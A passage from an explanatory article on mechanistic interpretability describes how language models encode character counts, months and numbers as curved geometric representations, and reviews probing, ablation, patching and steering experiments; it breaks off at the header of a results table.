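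A partly different set of heads measures the width of each completed line at the newline that ends it. Luger and colleagues later found that one of these heads also attends within split years and long words.

### Lining up the count with the width

The model represents the character count on one curve at the current token and the line width on another curve at the previous newline. An attention head can compare them through its queries and keys. Gurnee and colleagues used the attribution graph to identify a *boundary head*, which attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full.

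Gurnee and colleagues trained another 150 probes for the line width and compared them with the probes for the count. They measured the cosine similarities between the two sets in the residual stream, then again after multiplying the count probes by the head's $W_Q$ and the width probes by its $W_K$. The results for the two spaces, and for a random head in the same layer, were as follows.

| Space | Width most similar to a count of $i$ | Highest cosine similarity |
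|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $i$ | About 0.25 |
| QK space of the boundary head | Slightly more than $i$ | About 1 |
| QK space of a random head | Almost no pattern | Not given |

The boundary head therefore does two things. It brings two curves that are only weakly aligned in the residual stream into the same few dimensions, and it shifts one along the other. For a shift of $\epsilon$ characters, the comparison has four steps:

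1. $W_Q$ maps the activation at the current token to a query, which puts the count $i$ at a point on the first curve.
2. $W_K$ maps the activation at the newline to a key, which puts the width $k$ at a point on the second curve.
3. The two matrices together rotate the first curve so that each count $i$ lines up with the width $i + \epsilon$.
4. The dot product of query and key is therefore largest when the line is $\epsilon$ characters short of its maximum width, and this is where the head attends most to the newline.

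The same rotation works for every count, so one head can detect the approaching end of a line of any width. A single dimension would not be enough. If the model stored the count and width as positions on a line, a bilinear score would be proportional to $i \times k$, so for a fixed width it would increase with the count instead of peaking just before the limit.

A similarity of 1 depends partly on the choice of coordinates, as does any cosine in query-key space. The comparison also uses probe weights, while the head computes its queries and keys from activations. The researchers therefore also measured the head's attention on text. Its attention to the newline peaked at a particular number of remaining characters, as their analysis of the weights had predicted.

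### A line of 60 characters

A simplified version of the boundary head shows how the angles work. Suppose the count lies on a single circle and each additional character turns it by 2 degrees, close to the 1.9 degrees that T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports for Llama 3.1 8B.

If the maximum width is 60, the key at the newline is at 120 degrees. A count of $i$ is at $2i$ degrees, and a head with an offset of five characters adds 10 degrees to it. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

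$$s(i) = \cos\left(2i^\circ + 10^\circ - 120^\circ\right).$$

The score is highest when $i = 55$, since $110 + 10 = 120$. The head therefore attends most strongly to the newline when five characters remain.

This peak is broad because a cosine hardly changes near its maximum. The score is 1 at a count of 55, 0.9994 at 54 or 56, and 0.985 at 50 or 60. Softmax amplifies these differences, but not enough to make the peak narrow. Even if all scores were 20 times as large, moving from 55 to 50 would reduce the newline's weight relative to the other tokens by only 26%.

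More dimensions make the peak narrower. Suppose the count also sits on two faster circles, which turn by 4 and 6 degrees per character, for six dimensions in total. To shift the whole curve by five characters, the head rotates the three circles by 10, 20 and 30 degrees. If the circles contribute equally, the score at a count of 50 is the average of $\cos 10^\circ$, $\cos 20^\circ$ and $\cos 30^\circ$, which is 0.930. With the same factor of 20, the newline's relative weight now falls by 75%.

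A linear map can slide a circle along itself in this way because moving forward by one character always means turning by the same angle, but it can't do this for every curve. Gurnee and colleagues checked how closely a set of circles (Fourier components) could fit the model's curve. The circles explained at most 10% less of its variance than an equal number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The fit isn't exact, partly because the model distinguishes high counts less finely than low ones.

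Even with a narrow peak, the simplified head gives the same score to counts of 50 and 60, so its attention cannot show whether ten characters remain or none. A second head with a different offset resolves the ambiguity. Both heads in the table use the single circle.

| Count | Characters remaining | Head with offset 5 | Head with offset 15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.866 | 0.985 | −0.119 |
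| 45 | 15 | 0.940 | 1.000 | −0.060 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.000 |
| 55 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.866 | 0.119 |

The difference between the two columns of scores rises steadily towards the end of the line, although neither column alone is enough to identify the count. Around a count of 50, one more character changes the difference by about 0.012, which is about 20 times the change it makes to a single head's score when that score is at its peak.

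Claude 3.5 Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. One of these heads alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15.

The individual outputs are nearly one-dimensional, but their sum in the residual stream follows a curve in two dimensions, with the possible counts of characters remaining spaced about evenly along it. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. Two are probably enough because the model only needs this count near the end of a line, where it is small.

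### Deciding whether the next word fits

The boundary heads are about a third of the way through the model, and the features they activate don't depend on the next word. A line with eight characters left has room for "tin" but not for "aluminum", so the model still has to compare the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this comparison about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged the activations for each number of remaining characters and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages form gently curved lines in almost perpendicular subspaces.

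Suppose, for simplicity, that both lines are straight. If $r$ characters remain and the next word needs $j$, the relevant part of the activation is

$$x = r\,u + j\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The dot product $(u - v)\cdot x$ then equals $r - j$. The word fits if this is zero or more, so a flat boundary separates the cases that need a newline from those that don't. In the "aluminum" example, $r - j = 8 - 10 = -2$, and the model should break the line. If the model had added both numbers along the same direction instead, 8 remaining characters and a word of 10 would look the same as 10 remaining characters and a word of 8.

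The researchers applied the three-dimensional boundary they had found from the averages to individual tokens in real text. It separated places with and without a newline with an *AUC* of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random pair, one with a newline and one without, correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because a flat boundary in three dimensions is too simple, and others because the model guesses the next word wrong.

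Individual features reflect the same comparison. Late in the model, some features raise the probability of a newline, and they are active only when the likely next word is too long for the line. Others lower that probability when the word just fits. A few also make long words less likely in general, which helps if the model has predicted the wrong word.

The model could in principle be more thorough, taking the probability of every word too long to fit on the line and adding it to the newline's. To test this, the researchers removed the newlines from a prompt and compared the model's predictions with those for the original. The distributions were quite different, so the model doesn't seem to use this method.

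### Ablation and patching

To test whether the model's predictions depend on these curves, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the leading principal components of the average count activations at one early layer. As a control, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Deleting the count components made the model much worse at predicting newlines but had little effect on other tokens. The count subspace is therefore fairly specific to line breaking, although the experiment doesn't show that the curve's shape matters.

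They then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$, the patched activation is

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

With $c = 30$, for instance, twenty characters should remain, so "aluminum" should fit. The researchers made this change in three adjacent early layers at the last token of the prompt, "called". They also set the count at the preceding token, "also", six characters lower to keep the two tokens consistent. Varying $c$ changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when the researchers changed only the six-dimensional count subspace.

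The same two experiments worked for the count of characters remaining. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace for this count mainly harmed newline prediction, and replacing the average for the true count with the average for a different count changed the model's decision about "aluminum".

These interventions support the proposed sequence of steps, from the count to the remaining space to the newline. They provide less evidence about the curves between the tested points. Each patch moves the activation from one average to another, so positions away from the curve are never tested. The patching results also come from a single prompt, whereas the ablations cover many tokens.

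### Inputs that mislead the model

If the model measures a line from its last newline, a token that attracts the same attention heads should disturb the measurement. Gurnee and colleagues looked through other kinds of text for such a token and found "@@". In git diffs, which record changes to source code, this string marks the end of a header, and the model may need to measure a line's width from there rather than from the newline.

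Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line stopped the model from reliably predicting the newline. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@".

Any odd insertion might have this effect, so the researchers also tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it sharply, including ">>", "}}" and "||", and most of these were related to code or separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to reduce the newline's probability more. This correlation supports the account of those heads, but the strings may also affect the prediction in other ways.

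The string "@@" also caused errors when the model had to compare the lengths of two lines explicitly. The model underestimated the length of a line containing "@@", as if the count had restarted there. When the text after "@@" was itself longer than the other line, the model correctly chose the other line as shorter. Changing the order of the options made no difference.

### Open questions

The study covers one task in one model, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an existence proof rather than a general recipe. They think line breaking may have an unusually clear mechanism because it is common in training data and the model does it well. They also found similar rippled curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the row and column numbers of tables, but didn't trace how the model uses them. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (T-Tech and Bassi and Tomar, 2026) has since reported some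 of the same geometry in open models.

Parts of the line-breaking mechanism also remain unexplained. The study doesn't establish whether the model takes the longest earlier line as the maximum width or averages the most recent ones. It also doesn't explain how the model allows for uncertainty in its count, adapts when the width changes partway through a document, or handles a next word that consists of several tokens. The researchers relied entirely on features to explain how the model chooses the next word, and have no geometric description of that step.

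The findings also leave open how far to prefer curves over features as a description. The character count is a position on a curve, but the activities of the ten features specify it almost as well. Dictionaries of different sizes contained features with similar ranges, so the division into features isn't arbitrary. But it isn't completely fixed, because some features for the same range of counts respond differently depending on the line width.

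The feature and curve descriptions differ most on the boundary head, whose behaviour is a table of interactions between every count feature and every width feature in the feature description and a single rotation in the curve description. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail of the feature description a "complexity tax". The curve description is simpler, but it requires researchers to know which quantity the model is tracking and to have labels for it. In this study, they needed the features to identify that quantity.

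## Why training produces these shapes

Early word-embedding models such as word2vec give each word a single vector, learned only from which words appear near each other in text. These models have no layers and don't solve calendar problems, but they can also place the months on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that the circle comes from the statistics of text. They prove that, in word embeddings, one regularity in these statistics produces circles for cyclic concepts and rippled curves for ordered ones. They then compare these predictions with language models.

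### From co-occurrence to a circle

Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other (within 16 words in this study). The matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

measures how much more often two words co-occur than chance would predict. The argument has five steps:

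1. A word-embedding model approximately learns the strongest eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector assigns a number to every word such that multiplying by $M$ only rescales the whole list, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embeddings, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size.
2. For two months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart they are. Relative to chance, March and May co-occur as often as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*.
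3. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the months' part of the matrix unchanged. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves, $\cos(2\pi km/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi km/12)$, where $k$ is the number of cycles per year.
4. Co-occurrence falls with distance, so the slowest wave, $k = 1$, has the largest eigenvalue apart from the constant $k = 0$. PCA removes the constant by subtracting the average.
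5. The two leading coordinates of month $m$ are therefore proportional to $\cos(2\pi m/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi m/12)$, which puts the months on a circle in calendar order.

Symmetry alone would not be enough to spread the twelve months around a circle. Suppose months co-occurred only with months three, six or nine months away, as they might in quarterly accounts. The matrix would still be symmetric in this sense, but its leading wave would have four cycles per year. The twelve months would therefore fall on only three points, with March, June, September and December at the same one.

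### The eigenvalues for twelve months

Suppose the similarity between two months is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance, down to 1/64 for opposite months. The eigenvalue of the wave with $k$ cycles is the sum of these similarities, each weighted by the wave:

$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} 2^{-d}\cos(30^\circ kd) + 2^{-6}\cos(180^\circ k).$$

For the first two waves this gives

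$$\lambda_1 = 1 + 0.866 + 0.250 + 0 - 0.063 - 0.054 - 0.016 = 1.98,$$

$$\lambda_2 = 1 + 0.500 - 0.250 - 0.250 - 0.063 + 0.031 + 0.016 = 0.98.$$

Each eigenvalue belongs to both a cosine and a sine, so the coordinates of month $m$ are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos 30^\circ m,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin 30^\circ m,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos 60^\circ m,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin 60^\circ m,\ \dots\right).$$

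The first circle accounts for 44% of the variance. The second, which the months go around twice per year, accounts for 22%, and its radius is about 70% of the first's. Because the month sets both angles, the months lie on a closed curve rather than a torus. In a three-dimensional plot, the third coordinate rises and falls twice along the loop, bending it into a saddle that Karkada and colleagues call a "calendar Pringle".

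Their own formula for similarity is also exponential, but it adds the longer routes around the calendar, because when a text mentions April and January, the January may be the following year's. With the same halving, it gives 1.95 and 1.00.

### Sequences with two ends

Years don't wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are far apart. With similarity $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$ on a sequence that runs from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. If $\sigma = 1$, the first three complete 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the sequence, and their eigenvalues are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.08. The first two coordinates trace an open horseshoe, and each later coordinate adds a faster, smaller ripple.

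This also explains why linear probes can read dates well from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues' bound implies that ten waves explain at least about 94% of the variance in position along a long cyclic sequence cut open at one point.

Gurnee and colleagues reach similar curves from a different starting point, the need to fit many distinguishable values into few dimensions. Suppose a model needs 150 vectors around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions. In five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the five strongest eigenvectors, which are the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. If the original similarity has a very narrow peak, the five eigenvalues are almost equal, and the similarity between two points at an angle $\theta$ becomes

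$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta\right).$$

The similarity falls from 1 to zero at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises again to 0.2 on the opposite side. These ripples, called ringing, come from the missing fast waves. As expected, across the first layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the similarity between probes for the character count becomes more sharply peaked and the ripples grow.

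Their physical model produces ringing without an explicit Fourier calculation. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled closed curve. In three dimensions, they can form a curve like the seam of a baseball. The boundary heads use a linear map to slide the count curve along itself. The Fourier curve has such a map, but curves from this simulation generally don't.

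The co-occurrence argument applies to months and years because they are words with their own co-occurrence statistics. It doesn't directly explain the character-count curve, because no word in a text gives the number of characters since the last newline, but the argument from limited dimensions does explain that curve.

### A prediction for two cyclic variables

The same reasoning predicts when a torus should appear, though the derivation below is not a reported finding. Karkada and colleagues' theorem for periodic data covers any number of dimensions, but their two-dimensional tests with real words use US states, and a map of the states has edges, so it is not periodic.

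There are 84 phrases of the form "a Tuesday in March". If the similarity between two of them is the product of a month part $A$ and a weekday part $B$, each depending only on cyclic distance, then the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are products of a month wave and a weekday wave. Their eigenvalues are $\alpha_j\beta_k$, where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_k$ are the eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$. Waves that vary only with the month have $k = 0$ and form the month circle, and waves that vary only with the weekday have $j = 0$ and form the weekday circle.

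If all the eigenvalues are positive and decrease with frequency, these two circles are the four leading directions when

$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0} > \frac{\beta_2}{\beta_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_0} > \frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_0}.$$

Each variable's slowest wave must be stronger than the other variable's second wave. If similarity halves with each month and each day of distance, both conditions hold: the month's slowest wave (0.67) is stronger than the day's second wave (0.18), and the day's slowest wave (0.47) is stronger than the month's second wave (0.33). The largest eigenvalues after the constant are as follows.

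| Directions | Eigenvalue | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Month circle | $\alpha_1\beta_0 = 5.46$ | 2 |
| Weekday circle | $\alpha_0\beta_1 = 3.80$ | 2 |
| Second month wave | $\alpha_2\beta_0 = 2.71$ | 2 |
| Month and weekday waves multiplied | $\alpha_1\beta_1 = 2.55$ | 4 |

The 84 phrases then cover a torus in the first four components, although these hold only 24% of the variance. If any two different weekdays had a similarity of 0.8, they would be nearly interchangeable and the second condition would fail. The first four components would then contain the first and second month waves, and the plot would show a closed curve.

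If month and weekday influence word choice independently, the co-occurrence probabilities multiply. Their logarithms add, so $M$ is approximately the sum of a month part and a weekday part, without the multiplied waves. Karkada and colleagues derive this for one cyclic variable combined with yes-or-no attributes such as gender. If the two parts are instead the halving similarities of two cyclic variables, the torus would hold 51% of the variance. A test would require enough text with every combination, and embeddings that treat each phrase as a single word. Karkada and colleagues have already treated the 365 dates of the year as single words.

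### Cosine similarity and distance along a curve

Co-occurrence explains where a curve might come from, but not what distances on it mean. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates with the number of days separating them. They make two assumptions:

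- Values and representations correspond one to one, and the correspondence is continuous. For a closed and bounded set of values, this already guarantees that the representations have the same topology as the concept.
- For nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$.

They scale every representation $\phi(z)$ to length 1, so for two close values

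$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

A short step of length $d$ in the concept thus becomes a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in the representation. A path is made up of many short steps, so its length in the representation is proportional to its length in the concept, even though the straight-line distance between two representations may be a misleading measure of how far apart they are in the concept.

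Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each representation to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route between pairs along these links. For dates in OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, a model that produces one vector per text, the route lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with cyclic distance in days. The evidence was weaker for colours on a hue wheel.

In GPT-2 small, the years 1900 to 1999 lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but later years were further apart. Replacing each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

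This repair shows why it matters to choose the distance in advance. Any smooth curve without crossings matches some spacing of the years, because one can define the spacing by length along the curve. The good fit is informative because the formula is simple, but Modell and colleagues introduced that formula after the obvious distance had failed. Their links between neighbours can also create false shortcuts, which they often had to remove by hand.

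*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing activations with the model's own outputs, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how far apart any two months should be. For weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B, it fitted one curve to the activations and another to the probabilities of the possible answers, and found that distances along the two curves approximately agreed.

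The two theories conflict in one detail. If similarity is exactly exponential in the gap between two values, the squared distance between their representations is approximately proportional to that gap, so quartering the gap only halves the distance. On a smooth curve, quartering the gap would also quarter the distance. The second assumption of Modell and colleagues therefore fails if all the waves are present, but holds for a cyclic concept if only a few slow waves remain. This may be why they usually had to project their text embeddings onto a few principal components before distances matched.

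### Where the predictions hold and fail

The best evidence for the co-occurrence theory comes from word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. Month co-occurrence followed the exponential formula closely, except for each month's co-occurrence with itself. That exception shifts all the eigenvalues equally, so their order doesn't change. They fitted the formula to the co-occurrence counts, not to the embeddings, and the curves it predicted for months and years resembled those in the embeddings in both shape and frequency.

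They then set every co-occurrence between two months to the level expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words, such as "ski", supply the missing information because they appear more often near some months than others. Ten chosen seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore reflects the influence of the time of year on many words at once, and doesn't depend on texts that list months together. This makes the explanation more plausible for a large model trained on varied text.

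Predictions also matched activations in Gemma 2 2B for months, years and US states, though the comparison relies mainly on plots. The mismatches are informative:

- "May" sits off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, the prompt "The month of the year is May" makes the distortion fade over the layers, which a theory of fixed word vectors can't explain.
- Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations.
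- The years of the two world wars produce kinks in the Wikipedia curve, because so many articles discuss them.
- The theory usually gets the overall size of the curves wrong. Its simple version assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative.

Translation symmetry also doesn't explain why years are spaced logarithmically in GPT-2, because it treats every decade alike. Gurnee and colleagues' Fourier account likewise doesn't explain why Claude's resolution is coarser at high character counts.

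The circle is less reliable in other embeddings. The forum post *semantic phonons lattice vibrations in ai internals* examined 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, another kind of word embedding, and found the months in a loose arc, mostly out of order. The post attributes this to too few dimensions, since the exact theorem requires enough dimensions to reproduce the whole matrix. But Karkada and colleagues recovered good circles with far fewer dimensions than words, so the failure remains partly unexplained.

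Nonlinear networks may also depart from the linear theory when they have many dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial data with correlations like those between months. Linear and ReLU networks learned similar arrangements with two or three dimensions, but different ones with more, such as eight. Agreement with the linear theory in a few leading components is therefore weak evidence about how a large model arranges the rest.

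### Why the origin of a shape does not establish its use

A word2vec model can have a circle of months even though it has no later layers that could use it. A language model trained on the same kind of text could acquire the circle for the same reason, whether or not it ever calculates with months. GPT-2 fits this description, since it has clear calendar circles but fails at calendar arithmetic.

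There are also several possible explanations for a curve's extra dimensions. Karkada and colleagues attribute the ripples to faster waves in the data's statistics, while Gurnee and colleagues say the ripples keep many values distinguishable. Modell and colleagues suggest another advantage, that a curve through more dimensions lets the next layer read more functions of the value with a linear map. All three explanations could be true of the same curve, and we can't tell from its shape alone which ones are.

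Computation can also produce circles that co-occurrence can't explain. Across all modular addition problems, each pair of numbers being added occurs exactly once, and so does each pair of a first number and an answer. Since every pair is equally common, the matrix $M$ contains no information about the order of the numbers. The networks in the earlier section must have learned their circles from the relation between all three numbers. *Convergent Evolution* reports that circular representations also appear in models trained from scratch on ordinary addition when answers span several tokens, which requires the model to compute sums modulo 1,000.

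Number representations in pretrained models could come from either source. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 would arise if the similarity between numbers rose again at distances of 10, 20 and 30, for example because numbers with the same last digit appear in similar contexts. A similarity that only falls with distance would not produce these periods. *Convergent Evolution* found periodic components in all the number representations it studied, but only certain data, architectures, tokenizers and optimizers produced a geometry that linear classifiers can separate. A representation can therefore contain a periodic component that a later linear map cannot easily use.

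## Whether models compute with the shapes

Training can arrange a model's representations of the months in a circle whether or not the model needs the circle, so finding one is only weak evidence that the model uses it. Researchers make four claims about such shapes, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The shape is present | Distances between average activations fit it better than they fit rival shapes |
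| A probe can read it | A linear map places held-out values correctly and fails when the labels are shuffled |
| Changing it changes the output | A change to the shape's coordinates alone alters the answer as predicted, while the same change in random coordinates does not |
| Later steps use it as a shape | A later component computes with positions on the shape, in a way that a separate detector for each value can't explain |

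The last claim, that a model computes with the shape, is much harder to support than the others. As with the weekday circle, separate detectors for each month would also respond when the activation moves from one point to another. To show that a model uses the circle of months as a circle, researchers have to find a step that depends on how the months are arranged. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku depend on the arrangement of character counts in this way, since a single rotation lets them compare any count with any line width.

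### Six months after August

Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it works out which month is six months after August through the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, which leads to February. Rotating around the circle would give the same answer. August is at 240 degrees and six months add 180, which makes 420, or 60 after removing a full turn, and February is at 60 degrees.

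The model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, as well as ordinary addition problems with two numbers from 1 to 100. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it got 82% of the months, 92% of the weekdays and 97% of the hours right. Most of its errors were on questions that wrap around, such as two months after December.

To find where the model combines the two inputs, they used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a small subspace for one variable, such as the starting month. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October", with activations $h_o$ and $h_c$ at the last token. The method adjusts a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, until replacing $h_o$ with

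$$h = h_o + R R^T(h_c - h_o)$$

makes the model answer "December", which is two months after October. The researchers then measured how often the swap worked on new prompts.

Just before the multilayer perceptron in layer 18, researchers could swap either the starting point or the offset of a calendar question with over 95% success. Just after the perceptron, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work almost every time. The model therefore combines the inputs in this layer, before the circle of answers appears. Ordinary addition followed much the same pattern.

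The best evidence comes from copying between tasks. When the researchers copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying into month questions worked about as often as the model answers them correctly on its own, and copying worked at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks. Copies from month questions into addition problems produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The researchers had learned each subspace on a single task, so the training had not rewarded copying between tasks.

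These copies also rule out a rotation around the month circle at this layer. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on a circle of twelve. But when the researchers copied the two sums into addition problems, the model output different numbers. For questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copy still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Many of its errors therefore come from converting the sum into a month, such as 30 into June, rather than from the addition.

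### Adding with 28 neurons

A neuron in Llama's multilayer perceptrons reads the activation $h$ twice and multiplies the results:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h).$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron then adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its output vector. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output vectors lie largely in the answer subspace for addition. Nearly all the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours were among them. Switching off these 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's perceptron cut it only to 86%.

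The neurons form six groups, one for each period that the probes had recovered from ordinary addition, and each group writes to the plane of its own period. If $P_T$ projects onto the plane for period $T$ and $G_T$ is the matching group, the group contributes

$$z_T = \sum_{i \in G_T} a_i\,P_T d_i .$$

The direction of $z_T$ gives the remainder when the sum is divided by $T$. In questions about hours, for example, one neuron with period 5 responds through $g_i$ when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and through $u_i$ when the offset leaves remainder 1. Their product is large for the question "what is six hours after 15:00?", where the sum is 21 and the remainder is 1.

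This is the kind of multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. It is also fairly good evidence that Llama computes with circles, although these circles represent numbers rather than months. A lookup table for period 10 would need an entry for each of 100 pairs of remainders. The 28 neurons, spread over six periods, are far too few for that, so they must produce the answer together by adding vectors in a plane. About 17 of the 28 neurons respond to the two inputs separately in calendar questions, but in ordinary addition all of them respond to a mixture of both.

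Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the paper, compares the number circles to a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders, in the companion post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The post calls the circles "real computational objects used by the network" because steering along them changes the answer. It acknowledges in a footnote that this account is incomplete because the steering requires strong amplification. The experiments that copied activations between tasks are better evidence because they used activations at their natural size.

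The month circle therefore has a smaller role than it seemed to. Probes can read it at the token for "August", and changing it changes the answer, as Engels and colleagues showed in related models. But this is probably because the circle identifies the starting month, which the model then treats as the number 8. How Llama turns 14 into February is still unknown. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only questions that count forwards, so a model might use the circle differently to answer a question such as how many months separate July from September.

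### Moving along the curve or straight across it

By layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, the activations for different answers form a circle at the last token. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested how the output depends on this circle, using one curve through the average activations and another through the average output probabilities. It also fitted such curves for letters and ages, using activations reduced to 64 dimensions. The researchers moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, once along the activation curve and once in a straight line. At each step, they measured how far the output was from the curve of output probabilities, which describes the model's normal behaviour.

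The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is zero when they are identical.

| Task | Total distance, along the curve | Total distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Moving along the curve from Monday to Friday changed the most likely answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also notes that the straight line made the model predict words that aren't weekdays.

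The comparison is somewhat biased towards the curve, because steering along it changed only the 64 fitted dimensions, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. A more basic problem is that the curve was built to pass through the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so steering along it would make even a model with seven separate weekday states name the days in order. A better baseline would be a chain of straight segments from each day to the next. If the smooth curve gave more natural outputs than that chain, the positions between the days would matter too.

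The paper also reports the reverse experiment, which fixed a path along the curve of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For weekdays, the path found by the search matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Months and letters gave similar results, but ages reached only 0.47, compared with 0.24. This is stronger evidence, because the search could have found a path far from the curve. But the path probably still has to pass near Wednesday's activations for the model to output "Wednesday", so the objection about separate states still applies.

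Another experiment used a shape that the model could not have learned from how the words are normally used. The researchers assigned 25 unrelated nouns to a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words on it. The model learned which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved surface. Moving the activations along one direction of the surface changed the row with little effect on the column, and moving them along the other did the reverse.

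In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, weekday questions with bigger offsets formed additional circles, which together made a rough cylinder. Steering around the circles for bigger offsets made the model output the days in the same order but with more uncertainty. The cylinder's second dimension seems to track the model's confidence in its answer.

These experiments mostly concern the last stage of the computation. The researchers chose layer 28 because the answer should be complete by then, and in calendar questions the addition took place ten layers earlier. The experiments show that the output probabilities depend on where the activation is on the circle of answers, but not that the model used this circle to find the answer.

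### Training a model towards an ideal shape

If a model relies on a shape that is noisy in practice, tidying the shape should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B by training small additions to its weights, known as *low-rank adapters*. Their training objective never used the model's output. It was

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\frac{\|\hat\mu_v-\mu_v\|^2}{r_0^2} + \lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}-\tau\right)^2,$$

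where $\hat\mu_v$ is the average position for a value $v$, $\mu_v$ is its ideal position, and $r_0$ sets the scale. The second term controls how widely activations scatter around their averages, relative to the original model.

For the month questions, the ideal positions were points on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 in layer 18, with one set for the starting month and another for the offset. Sums went up to 24 in training and 96 in testing. For line breaking, the target was a helix in layer 5 whose three coordinates all depend on the character count. Line widths went up to 150 characters in training and 300 in testing. The error is the number of characters between the model's first newline and the correct position.

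| Version of the model | Months correct | Line-breaking error | Fit to the ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
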